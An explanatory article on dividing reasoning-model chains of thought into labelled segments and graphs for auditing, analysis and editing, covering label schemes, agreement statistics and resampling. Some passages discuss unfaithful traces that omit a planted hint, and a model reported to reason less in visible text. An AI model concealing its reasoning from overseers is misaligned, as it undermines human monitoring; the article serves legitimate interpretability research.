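# Using labelled segments of reasoning text to audit, analyse and edit a language model's chain of thought

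## Reasoning traces and why one would divide them up

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. That working is the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. On a hard mathematics question such a model will typically restate the problem, try an approach, do some arithmetic, doubt the result and go back over it, all in more or less ordinary prose, and only then commit to an answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, one response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which these models read and write.)

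The software developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that developers train the model to write in a scratchpad first, and that special markers separate the scratchpad from the final answer. The scratchpad contains ordinary text.

Researchers who study traces often cut them into segments, usually single sentences, and label each segment by its function, such as planning or calculating. Some also draw arrows between segments to show which earlier segments each one uses, which turns the trace into a reasoning graph. In a short trace invented for illustration, the question is how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit stands for a value from 0 to 15, and four bits are enough to hold any of those values.

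1. I need to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has.
2. It has five digits, and each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits.
3. So that makes 5 × 4 = 20 bits.
4. Wait, check the leading digit.
5. The digit 6 is 0110 in binary.
6. That starts with a zero, and a leading zero does not count.
7. So the number has 20 − 1 = 19 bits.
8. The answer is 19.

Real traces are messier. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, print what an actual model wrote for this question, and the first 74 sentences alone fill more than two pages. The model got to 20 bits almost at once. It then decided to convert the number to decimal as a cross-check, found 419,430, noted that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and concluded 19. Now it had two answers. It redid the decimal arithmetic line by line, got 419,430 again, and only after that, nearly sixty sentences after its first "20 bits",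 did it suggest that leading zeros might explain the difference. (Even then it went on dithering for a while.)

### One token at a time

The model produces sentence (8) by the same process as sentence (1). It takes the question together with everything it has written so far, runs this text through its layers, and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the model runs again on the slightly longer text. If q is the question and x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of the trace, the probability of the whole trace is

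p(x₁, …, x_T | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(x_T | q, x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Each factor has a longer condition than the one before it, so the last token depends on every earlier one.

The model's activations are the numbers it computes when turning text into probabilities. Every layer produces a new set of activations at each position in the text, and an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions. Activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that position. Bogdan and colleagues did most of their work with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model with 48 layers.

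Because the program draws tokens at random, the same question can lead to very different traces. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the randomness. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to make up a given share of the total probability. Bogdan and colleagues set temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, which still leaves plenty of variation. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each, they kept one trace that reached the right answer and one that didn't.

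Those twenty traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Studying a trace of that length whole means considering almost 8.9 million possible dependencies between an earlier and a later token, even without distinguishing which layer carried the influence. Older methods for looking inside language models mostly concern the single pass through the layers that produces one token. A trace strings thousands of these passes together, and the output of each becomes input to all later ones.

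Cutting the trace into sentences reduces the 8.9 million pairs to about 10,300, which a computer can go through, and a person can read the interesting ones. Bogdan and colleagues also prefer sentences because a single token such as "6" has no identifiable function by itself, while a paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a change of mind. Sentences often match what a reader would call a step. Dividing the trace this way still assumes that sentences are useful units, which nothing in the mechanics guarantees, since the model samples tokens and has no built-in unit called a step.

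People use divided traces mainly for auditing, analysis and intervention. Auditing means searching the segments for mistakes, or for conduct that the people responsible for the model would want to know about. Analysis means measuring which segments, and which kinds of segment, affect the answer. Intervention means changing segments and letting the model continue. The motives for intervening mentioned in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) include removing a step that might lead to unsafe output and starting the model off with a stronger model's reasoning.

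### What happens when someone changes the text

Suppose a researcher changes sentence (5) of the example to the false statement "The digit 6 is 1110 in binary" and gives the trace back to the model.

The activations for sentences (1) to (4) stay the same, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, because the text of those sentences is unchanged and activations depend only on text up to their own position. The model has to compute everything again from the altered word onward. This is why companies that serve these models can save money by storing the results for text a model has already processed and reusing them as long as the opening of the text stays identical. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, warns that when the company's servers drop a block of reasoning from a conversation, the stored material changes from that block's position onward.

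The researcher can then either keep the old sentences (6), (7) and (8) or replace them. If they are kept, their words stay the same, but the activations underneath them differ, because every later position draws on the altered sentence (5). The other option is to cut the trace after (5) and have the model write the rest again, so that the words can change too. The model might write that there is no leading zero and that 20 was right all along, or it might correct the slip, since 1110 is fourteen. These are different experiments, because with the old ending in place the model may do little more than copy "19 bits" from sentence (7).

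Either way, the model keeps no separate memory of the text before the edit, because its activations depend only on its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the text so far. A model may still react to an edit, but only because the altered text contains something odd, such as a sentence that contradicts the one before.

In the second kind of experiment, the researcher holds part of the trace fixed, and this part is called the prefix. A rollout is one complete continuation from the prefix to an answer. A single rollout is weak evidence because the next one may end differently, so researchers use resampling, which means drawing many rollouts from the same prefix and looking at the distribution of answers. With 100 rollouts, a common number in this work, the share that ends in a given answer has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

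The real 66666 trace shows how much the final answer can depend on one sampled sentence. Bogdan and colleagues sampled alternatives to the sentence where the model turned to decimal conversion, and they print five of them. Two led to a correct answer; one proposed the decimal conversion in different words, and the other planned to convert the number step by step. The remaining three led to wrong answers, including one that began by correctly noting that the first digit is 0110 in binary.

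Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue from this sort of variation in *Thought Branches* that reading a single trace closely is an inadequate way to find out what caused what, because the trace is only one sample from the model's distribution over many possible traces. Even if they are right about causal questions, close reading can still be useful for others. For example, it can show whether sentence (3) contains an arithmetic error, which doesn't depend on the other rollouts.

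### Influence and faithfulness

People can easily confuse whether a trace's text influences the answer with whether it accurately describes what produced the answer. Researchers call the second property faithfulness.

Suppose a researcher deletes sentences (4) to (6) of the example and everything after them, and the model then mostly answers 20. The deleted sentences had influence, but they may not have been faithful. Perhaps the model got from 20 to 19 by considering the leading zero. Or perhaps it had seen the question in training, its activations already favoured 19 by the time it wrote "wait", and the remark about the zero was a plausible step towards an answer it would have given anyway. The text would be the same in both cases. The deletion might well change the answer in both cases too, because without those sentences the model continues from text that gives 20.

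In an experiment by Macar and colleagues, reasoning text influenced a model's answers without being a faithful account of what produced them. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with an added line saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They picked out traces that ended at that option without mentioning the professor, so the traces omitted something that had affected the answer. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the opening part of such a trace, and let the model continue. The model chose the professor's option more often than it otherwise would have, and the effect tended to be stronger when the pasted part was longer.

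Conversely, a sentence can reliably predict the answer but have little effect on it. In a test of how a model screens job applicants, the same researchers found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

Editing experiments provide direct evidence about how reasoning text influences the model's output. Checking whether the text is faithful requires something outside it to compare it with, such as a hint that the researcher planted or a reading of the model's activations.

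### Who can do this work

Auditing requires access to the trace. Editing also requires a model that accepts a prefilled trace, meaning one that somebody else has supplied in whole or in part as though the model had just written it. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download, allow both. The researcher writes out the question, the marker that opens the reasoning and any chosen reasoning text, then runs the model from there. The activations are available as well. Napa and colleagues reported that the interfaces to the proprietary frontier models available as of May 2026 did not support prefilling the chain of thought. They worked with four open models instead (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 model).

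Anthropic still applies this restriction, and its documentation now covers Claude Fable 5.2. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form. Customers can send it back so that the model can continue where it left off, but they may not edit or rearrange the latest blocks, and the server ignores any text they put in the empty field. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject any request that supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may also lead to a refusal.

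OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. According to the GPT-5.5 version of its guide, OpenAI offers summaries on request and encrypted reasoning for reuse, but no access to the raw tokens. Google offers summaries and an encrypted "thought signature", according to documentation that covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the trace. One can divide the summary into sentences and label them, but another model wrote them and the original model never conditioned on them, so editing them has no effect on the original model's output.

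Users can see the reasoning traces of open-weight models, including OpenAI's. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks anyone who hosts its gpt-oss models to return the raw chain of thought by default, but says its own hosted models will not do so for now. Together AI, which rents out access to open-weight models from several developers, returns the reasoning in a field next to the answer. In practice, outsiders do this work on open-weight models, and only a commercial developer's own staff can do it on that developer's closed models. Results from one group may not carry over to the other. Napa and colleagues, for example, suspect that closed frontier models would be the best at detecting tampering with their traces.

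Access may soon not be the only obstacle. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a method called recurrent depth, which improved the performance of OpenAI's then-unreleased Astra but also meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. In general, a recurrent-depth model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it emits a token, so it can do more work per token without writing it down. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers see Astra reasoning less in visible text, and noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. Even someone with such a model's weights and full trace would find less of its computation in the text, and editing every sentence would still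 leave out the steps that were never written down.

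## Cutting a trace into segments and labelling them

Somebody has to decide where one segment of a model's written reasoning ends and the next begins. A sentence such as "Therefore x is 17, but I should double-check" is awkward for most methods because it both states a result and expresses doubt about it.

### Ways to cut

The easiest method is to split the text wherever the model left a blank line. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1's answers to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They got 915 paragraphs, about 24 per answer, with an average of a little over three sentences in each. Blocks of that size show fairly well what the model is doing over a longer stretch. But a block may contain both a calculation and the check that follows it, and one label then has to cover both.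 The split also depends on formatting habits. A model that sets each equation on its own line produces more paragraphs than one that doesn't, even if the reasoning is the same.

Most researchers split traces into sentences. A simple program can do this at full stops and question marks, though it needs exceptions for decimals, abbreviations and numbered lists, which are common in mathematical text. Even a perfect splitter leaves the sentence about 17 in one piece. An annotator can then give it one label, and leave out half of what it does, or give it two. Li and colleagues gave each sentence one label, for its primary function, while the labelling prompt of Bogdan and colleagues allows several. Two labels preserve more information, but the average for "checking" sentences then includes one that also announces a result, and deleting that sentence to test its effect removes both the check and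 the result.

Cutting at clauses handles this case by putting "Therefore x is 17" and "but I should double-check" in separate segments. It works badly for "If x is even, then x² is even", because the first clause is not an assertion on its own. Clauses are also harder for a program to find than full stops.

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) starts a new segment only at a sentence whose first three words are a common opening, such as "wait let me". A sentence with an unusual opening joins the segment before it, so a recalculation can stay together with the "wait" that led to it. The method uses only the words "therefore x is" from the sentence about 17. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot label anything smaller than a sentence.

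The remaining option is to let a language model choose the cuts. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) numbered every word of a trace and had GPT-5 return the first and last word of each segment along with a label, so GPT-5 can cut in the middle of a sentence. They also told GPT-5 to skip filler and to leave text untagged when unsure, so some text, such as "I should double-check", may end up in no segment. Their prompt is inconsistent about text that serves two purposes. It forbids overlapping segments, but in its first worked example ("We add 2 and 3 to get 5"), the final 5 belongs to both a calculation and a final answer. People later checked a sample of GPT-5's labels, but not its segment boundaries.

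### Four label schemes

Bogdan and colleagues use eight functions suited to mathematical problem solving. Li and colleagues took theirs from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how people learn mathematics. In 1985 Schoenfeld published a theory based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided their work into six kinds of episode, such as reading, planning and verifying. Li and colleagues added a seventh label, Monitor, for the "Hmm" and "Wait" that reasoning models write between episodes.

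Jeong and colleagues started from the four stages of problem solving in George Polya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, and look back. They split these into 28 operations and kept eight common ones for their main analysis. Lee and colleagues got their seven categories by clustering, without writing a scheme in advance. The table roughly matches the four schemes by function.

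| What the text does | Bogdan's eight functions | Schoenfeld labels | Polya-based operations | ReasonOps clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | problem setup | Read | extraction, direct mapping | Grounding |
| Decides what to do next | plan generation | Plan | decomposition | Initiating, Constraining |
| Recalls a fact or formula | fact retrieval | Analyze | recall | Grounding |
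| Draws a conclusion without calculating | no separate label | Analyze | deduction | Inferring |
| Calculates | active computation | Implement | algebraic manipulation, arithmetic computation | no separate label |
| Floats an idea | uncertainty management | Explore | none of the eight | Hypothesizing |
| Hesitates or backtracks | uncertainty management | Monitor | none of the eight | Backtracking, Qualifying |
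| Checks earlier work | self checking | Verify | none of the eight | Initiating |
| Gathers results | result consolidation | Implement | none of the eight | Inferring |
| States the answer | final answer emission | Implement | final answer | Inferring |

Gaps in a set of labels limit what researchers can measure with it. Jeong and colleagues' full list of 28 operations includes detecting errors and validating a strategy, but the eight they kept can't be used to measure how much a model checks its work. ReasonOps has no cluster for calculation, presumably because calculations don't have a standard opening.

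In all the hand-written schemes, a label records what the text does, regardless of how well it does it. For example, Jeong and colleagues told their annotators that a wrong calculation still counts as arithmetic computation.

Here is the invented trace about the base-16 number 66666 again, labelled by hand from the published definitions of two of the schemes.

| Sentence | Bogdan's eight functions | Schoenfeld labels |
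|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to find how many binary digits … | problem setup | Read |
| 2. It has five digits, and each … four bits. | fact retrieval | Analyze |
| 3. So that makes 5 × 4 = 20 bits. | active computation | Implement |
| 4. Wait, check the leading digit. | uncertainty management or self checking | Verify |
| 5. The digit 6 is 0110 in binary. | fact retrieval | Analyze |
| 6. … a leading zero does not count. | fact retrieval | Analyze |
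| 7. So the number has 20 − 1 = 19 bits. | active computation | Implement |
| 8. The answer is 19. | final answer emission | Implement |

The two schemes label sentence (8) differently. Li and colleagues' guidebook for annotators has no label for final answers and counts a conclusion that follows a calculation as Implement. Calculation therefore makes up three eighths of this trace under the guidebook, but a quarter under Bogdan and colleagues' scheme. Sentence (4) fits two of their definitions because it contains both a "wait" and a "check". Under the guidebook, sentence (4) is Verify because it explicitly calls for a check; a bare "Wait" would be Monitor. Sentence (6) is partly an inference, and fact retrieval is only the closest of Bogdan and colleagues' eight functions.

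In sentences (5) to (7), the model recalls and calculates in order to check its earlier answer, so one could also reasonably label all three as self checking. Li and colleagues handle this by labelling paragraphs as well as sentences. Each paragraph is labelled General, Explore or Verify, and every paragraph that is part of a check is labelled Verify, even if it contains only algebra. The sentences inside keep their own labels, so an annotator can record both a plan and the check it belongs to. If sentences (4) to (8) formed a paragraph, one sentence would count as checking under the sentence labels and five would under the paragraph labels.

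### How ReasonOps finds its categories

Lee and colleagues collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. They describe all of this text as raw reasoning, but two of the models are Claude models, so some of it may be Anthropic's summaries of the reasoning.

1. Take the first three words of every sentence, in lower case and without punctuation or numbers. "Wait, let me recompute that" gives "wait let me".
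2. Keep an opening only if it appears in at least 100 different traces and in traces from at least three benchmarks, and if all three words are among the 2,000 commonest in the corpus. These filters remove one-off phrases and subject matter such as "the double bond", which is frequent in chemistry. They left 5,464 openings.
3. Cut each trace at every sentence that begins with one of the surviving openings.
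4. Convert each opening into a vector, a list of numbers, using a small embedding model called e5-small-v2. Phrases with similar meanings get nearby vectors.
5. Group the vectors by K-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. It tries to make the sum of ‖vᵢ − m₍ᵢ₎‖² small, where vᵢ is the vector of opening i and m₍ᵢ₎ the centre of its group. The outcome depends on where the centres start, so Lee and colleagues used 30 different starts.
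6. Do this for each K from 6 to 11, and keep the K for which a language model's own sorting of held-out segments agrees best with the clusters. Seven won.
7. Have a language model name and describe each cluster from its commonest openings and a few example segments.

After that, labelling a new trace only requires looking up each segment's opening in a table. Labelling the whole corpus took under two minutes, without paying for a language model to read it.

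To check the categories, Lee and colleagues asked three language models to sort 350 held-out segments, 50 from each cluster, using the clusters' names, descriptions and twelve most common openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the clusters 76.0% of the time, GPT-5.4-Mini 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 69.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters are recognisable but weaker evidence that they capture the purpose of the text, because the clusters consist of openings and the models could match segments against the listed ones.

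The opening words can mislead. Lee and colleagues print a labelled trace in which a model looks for the integer roots of a polynomial. "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labelled Hypothesizing, and the closing sentence, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2", is labelled Qualifying, a category meant for caveats and complications. A human reader would call both inferences. The clustering also groups "let me think" with "let me verify" under Initiating, which makes verification harder to study.

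### Having a language model apply the labels

Applying the hand-written schemes requires understanding the text. People can do this, but slowly, so they usually write the definitions and label a sample, and a language model labels the rest. The researchers then report how well the model's labels agree with the human ones. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the segments, with the problem and the complete trace in the prompt.

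A good set of written rules makes a large difference. In Li and colleagues' project, two of the authors each labelled five responses with a draft guidebook and then revised it, and three trained annotators labelled the remaining responses, for a total of 3,087 sentences. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 59.5% of sentences when it had only a basic prompt, and on 68.1% with the guidebook and some examples. For paragraphs the figure rose from 44.4% to 75.7%. (On the 30% of sentences that they set aside for testing, they give GPT-4.1 80.5% with the guidebook and examples. That is a big jump for what looks like the same set-up.)

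Raw percentages like these can flatter a labeller. If 90% of segments are calculation, a program that always answers "calculation" is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. In the ReasonOps test, a seventh of the segments came from each cluster, so pₑ is 1/7 and Claude Haiku's 76.0% gives a kappa of (0.760 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.72.

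Lee and colleagues also used this measure to choose the number of clusters. Kappa with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.693 for seven clusters, 0.648 for nine, and between 0.558 and 0.611 for the other cluster counts. However, the same model's 69.7% in the later test of the seven clusters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65, which is no better than the score for nine. Seven is a sensible choice, but these numbers don't show that models' reasoning naturally divides into seven categories.

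Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It takes pₒ as the share of annotator pairs that agree and calculates pₑ from the overall frequency of each label. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used when labels are missing and can treat some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful for ratings on a scale. For unordered labels with none missing, it is very close to Fleiss's kappa unless the sample is tiny.

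### How reliable the labels are

Jeong and colleagues had seven people, three of whom co-wrote the paper, check 84 of GPT-5's segments. Three people checked each segment. All three agreed on 50 segments, and at least two agreed on 81. Any two people checking the same segment agreed about 72% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.666. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 segments, or 76.2%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.715, so it agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with each other. The sample is small, and the 76.2% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way.

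An overall agreement figure can also hide large differences between labels. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning behind socially biased answers. It used yes-or-no labels for whole traces, whereas the other schemes label segments. Two of the authors first tried the scheme on 12 traces. Their kappa was 0.80 for unsupported assumptions about a social group, but 0.25 for acknowledging bias and zero for reflecting on the intent of the question. After rewriting the instructions, they agreed perfectly on nearly every label, but they measured this on the same 12 traces they had used to revise the instructions.

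They then labelled 100 traces and compared the results with those of DeepSeek-V3.2. Kappa ranged from 0.84, for bringing in outside knowledge about a demographic group, to 0.07, for reasoning left unresolved. On that last label the model agreed with the human answer 77% of the time, but chance would have produced about 75% because most traces did not have the label. Ramineni and colleagues dropped it and "missing logic", which had a kappa of 0.18, because both were below their cut-off of 0.3. They kept outside knowledge about the topic, which had a kappa of exactly 0.30. DeepSeek-V3.2 went on to label about 251,000 traces.

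Annotators can agree about what a text contains and still disagree about how to label it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared formal logic with everyday inference and had annotators classify whole traces under headings such as formal, mixed and undetermined. For reasoning models, the annotators largely agreed about which signals of formal or everyday reasoning were present, but disagreed about which single heading the trace should have. Separate yes-or-no labels for each signal would remove much of that problem, but not all of it for the non-reasoning models in the study, because annotators still disagreed about those models' traces when they considered the signals one at a time.

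The sentence about 17 is a small example of the same difficulty. Two annotators may agree that it contains a result and a doubt but still choose different labels if they can assign only one.

### What a 25% error does to a finding

GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority on about a quarter of Jeong and colleagues' sample. A researcher might use labels with that error rate to claim that planning sentences matter most. Bogdan and colleagues reported a similar result, that planning and uncertainty-management sentences affected the final answer more than recall or calculation sentences did.

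Suppose 155 of 1,000 sentences are planning, the same share as in Bogdan and colleagues' data, and that planning sentences have an average importance of 0.20 and other sentences 0.10 (both averages are invented). If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the labeller correctly labels 116 planning sentences and misses 39. It also mislabels 211 of the other 845 sentences, and if those errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong labels, about 30 of these sentences are labelled as planning. The group labelled as planning then has 146 sentences, 79% of them correctly labelled. Its average importance is 0.18, against 0.105 for all other sentences, so the measured gap is 0.075 instead of the true 0.10.

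In general,

observed gap = (a − b) × true gap,

where a is the share of sentences labelled planning that really are planning, and b is the share of all the others that really are. In the example a − b is about 0.75. It can be much lower for a rare category. If the labeller only had to choose between "planning" and "not planning" and made the same 25% of errors, all 211 mistakes would land in the planning group. Only 36% of that group would be genuine, and the observed gap would be 0.03.

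Random labelling errors make a real difference look smaller, so a researcher who still finds one has probably understated it. But labelling errors are seldom random. In Li and colleagues' test data, human annotators marked about 20% of sentences as Verify, while GPT-4.1 marked 28%. More than a third of the sentences GPT-4.1 marked as Verify belonged in other categories, mostly Analyze or Implement.

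The effect of labelling errors on the claim about planning depends on which labels are confused. Confusing planning with uncertainty management does little harm to the broader finding that both outweigh calculation, but it can easily reverse the order of the two. This confusion is likely because Bogdan and colleagues' prompt includes "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management. A sentence in which a model suggests converting 66666 to decimal as a cross-check could therefore be labelled planning, uncertainty management or self checking.

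Labelling errors that depend on a sentence's importance are worse still, because they can create a gap between categories where there is none. A labeller that reads the complete trace, as GPT-4o did, may label a calculation as planning because later text shows that it changed the course of the solution. Suppose planning and other sentences both average 0.10, but the 30 sentences wrongly labelled as planning are unusually influential and average 0.40. The planning group then averages 0.16 and the rest 0.09. These averages are hard to tell apart from the 0.18 and 0.105 of the first example, where planning really did matter twice as much.

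A kappa for the whole scheme cannot distinguish these two cases. To do so, researchers could ask people to label a sample of the most influential sentences without seeing the rest of the trace, then count how many they still call planning.

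## Linking segments into a graph

A list of labels does not show how the segments of a trace depend on one another. In the real trace about 66666, Bogdan and colleagues' scheme labels both the calculation that gave 20 and the one that gave 19 as active computation. The labels show that the model calculated, expressed doubt and calculated again, but not which calculation the final answer depends on, or whether the model corrected the other one or dropped it.

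A reasoning graph adds this information with arrows between its segments, which are called nodes. In the graphs in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), for example, steps with no path to the final answer form disconnected branches. Abandoned lines of thought would likely appear in these branches.

### ReasoningFlow's nodes and arrows

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has probably the most detailed scheme of this kind. (This is not the Lee who co-wrote *ReasonOps*.) Most of its nodes are sentences, but it splits a sentence when the clauses do different jobs. The sentence about 17, for example, becomes two nodes, a result and a plan to check it.

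The paper's text gives eight node labels, but its table lists nine. The extra label is Context, which covers text the user supplied, such as the question. The graph needs it so that arrows can start from that text, but annotators never have to choose it for anything the model wrote. The main labels for the model's own text are Planning, Reasoning and Reflection (an opinion about earlier text, such as "This seems off"). The other five are special cases of Reasoning: Fact (recalled knowledge), Restatement, Assumption (something the model supposes for the sake of argument), Example, and Conclusion (any answer to the question that the model asserts, including one it later abandons).

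There are 14 kinds of arrow:

| What the arrow concerns | Arrow labels |
|---|---|
| How a segment follows from earlier ones | infer (premise to result), execute (plan to the step that carries it out), restate (original to repetition), elaborate-fact (general fact to a more specific one), exemplify (idea to example) |
| Where a plan comes from | proceed (whatever prompted the plan), verify (claim to the plan to check it), decompose (plan to a part of it), backtrack (plan to an alternative) |
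| Opinions about earlier text | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether two claims agree | support, attack |

If the model writes "Wait, no" after a faulty sum, the arrow between the two segments has the label "negative". If it writes out the corrected sum, the arrow from the faulty sum to the corrected one has the label "attack".

Arrows always run from an earlier node to a later one, since a sentence can't draw on one that the model hasn't written yet. The graph therefore has no loops. The rule is awkward when a model makes a claim first and justifies it afterwards. If the claim and the reason are in one sentence, the annotation instructions are to leave the sentence whole. If the reason is in a separate sentence, no arrow can run from it back to the claim.

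### The example trace as a graph

Here is the short invented trace again, with labels and arrows chosen by hand from the published definitions. Some of them are debatable.

| Node | Label | Incoming arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to find how many binary digits … | Restatement | restate from the question |
| 2a. It has five digits, | Reasoning | infer from the question |
| 2b. and each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. | Fact | none |
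| 3. So that makes 5 × 4 = 20 bits. | Conclusion | infer from 2a and 2b |
| 4. Wait, check the leading digit. | Planning | verify from 3 |
| 5. The digit 6 is 0110 in binary. | Fact | execute from 4 |
| 6a. That starts with a zero, | Reasoning | infer from 5 |
| 6b. and a leading zero does not count. | Fact | none |
| 7. So the number has 20 − 1 = 19 bits. | Reasoning | infer from 3, 6a and 6b |
| 8. The answer is 19. | Conclusion | infer from 7, attack from 3 |

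We can find what the answer was inferred from by following the infer arrows backwards from (8). They lead to (7), then to (3), (6a) and (6b), and then to (2a), (2b) and (5). They don't reach sentence (1), because it repeats the question and nothing later uses it. Sentence (4) prompted the check but supplied no premise, so we reach it only if we also follow execute arrows.

The attack arrow from (3) to (8) should not count as contributing to the final answer, because it records that 19 contradicts 20. Sentence (3) still contributes through (7), where the model got 19 by subtracting one from 20, the answer it was about to reject.

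If the model had also started a decimal conversion and given up halfway, the sentences about it would form a branch with no arrows leading to (8). Such branches matter when looking for mistakes, because most of the erroneous steps that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found had no connection to the final answer.

### Drawing the arrows automatically

A trace with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible forward arrows. QwQ-32B, one of five models in the ReasoningFlow study, produced traces averaging about 456 nodes on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, which gives more than 100,000 possible arrows per trace. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces in three stages.

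1. **Segmentation.** A program splits the trace into paragraphs, and a language model splits the paragraphs into nodes. When models had to cut up a whole trace at once, they often changed the wording or returned segments of more than 10,000 characters.
2. **Node labels.** The model labels all the nodes in one go. A separate query picks out the Conclusions, because otherwise some traces ended up without any.
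3. **Arrows.** Each node gets its own query, in which the model names the earlier nodes that this node depends on and labels each arrow. It is supposed to choose the smallest set that is sufficient. The prompt offers only the arrow labels that the node's type allows; a positive arrow, for instance, can end only at a Reflection.

An average QwQ trace on AIME takes about 456 arrow queries. This is a compromise between asking for the whole graph in one answer and asking about 100,000 pairs separately. The whole annotation cost about $2,600.

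Four of the researchers had first tested the scheme by annotating 31 traces by hand. Two people annotated each trace independently, using the same segmentation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for arrows.

The agreement figure for arrows, an alpha of 0.919, covers 122,630 pairs of nodes, nearly all of which have no arrow. In the automatic graphs, a node has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows on average. At that density, only 2 or 3% of the hand-annotated pairs would have an arrow, and two people who drew completely different arrows would still agree on about 95% of pairs because both had left almost all of them unconnected. Alpha would be about zero in that case, so 0.919 is a good result, but it still means roughly one disputed pair for every six arrows that an annotator drew.

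The main measure for the automatic annotation is F1, which combines the share of the model's arrows that are right with the share of the human arrows that it found. The best F1 scores were 0.865 for node labels and 0.646 for arrows. Unlike alpha, F1 gives no credit for pairs that both sides left unconnected, but the gap between people and models also appears in alpha. Alpha between the best Gemini model and the human annotators was 0.677 on arrows, which means about four times as much disagreement as between two people. On node labels it was 0.820, not far below the human figure.

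Two details make the arrows in the full dataset harder to judge. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, the stronger Gemini model kept failing to respond, so a cheaper one with an arrow F1 of 0.583 annotated them instead. A person also corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, and measured against the corrected versions, the arrow F1 was 0.869. But someone correcting a graph can easily leave a plausible but wrong arrow in place, and Lee, Agarwal and colleagues expect that annotation from scratch would give a lower figure.

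### Trees, typed graphs and merged traces

A tree is simpler to build because each node is attached to only one earlier node. Earlier researchers built trees from whole paragraphs. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, built them from smaller segments of traces on programming tasks. A language model attached each segment, in order, to an existing node as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing.

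A sentence like (7) needs both the 20 from (3) and the zero from (6a), but a tree can link it to only one of them. For this reason, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prefers forward-only graphs, which it describes as a compromise between trees and unrestricted graphs. To keep the work manageable, the language model chooses a step's parents only from the current main branch and a few endpoints of other branches. As a result, a step can't link back to something in the middle of an abandoned branch, even if the model reused it.

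In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label every pair of an earlier and a later segment. It assigned each pair one of five relations (inference, background, observation, meta-reflection or repetition) or "none", and rated the strength of the link from 0 to 10. Their segments are fairly long, so traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 62 nodes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then merged segments that repeat each other, which can create loops. If a result appears both before and after a check, merging the two statements leaves one arrow from the result to the check and another back.

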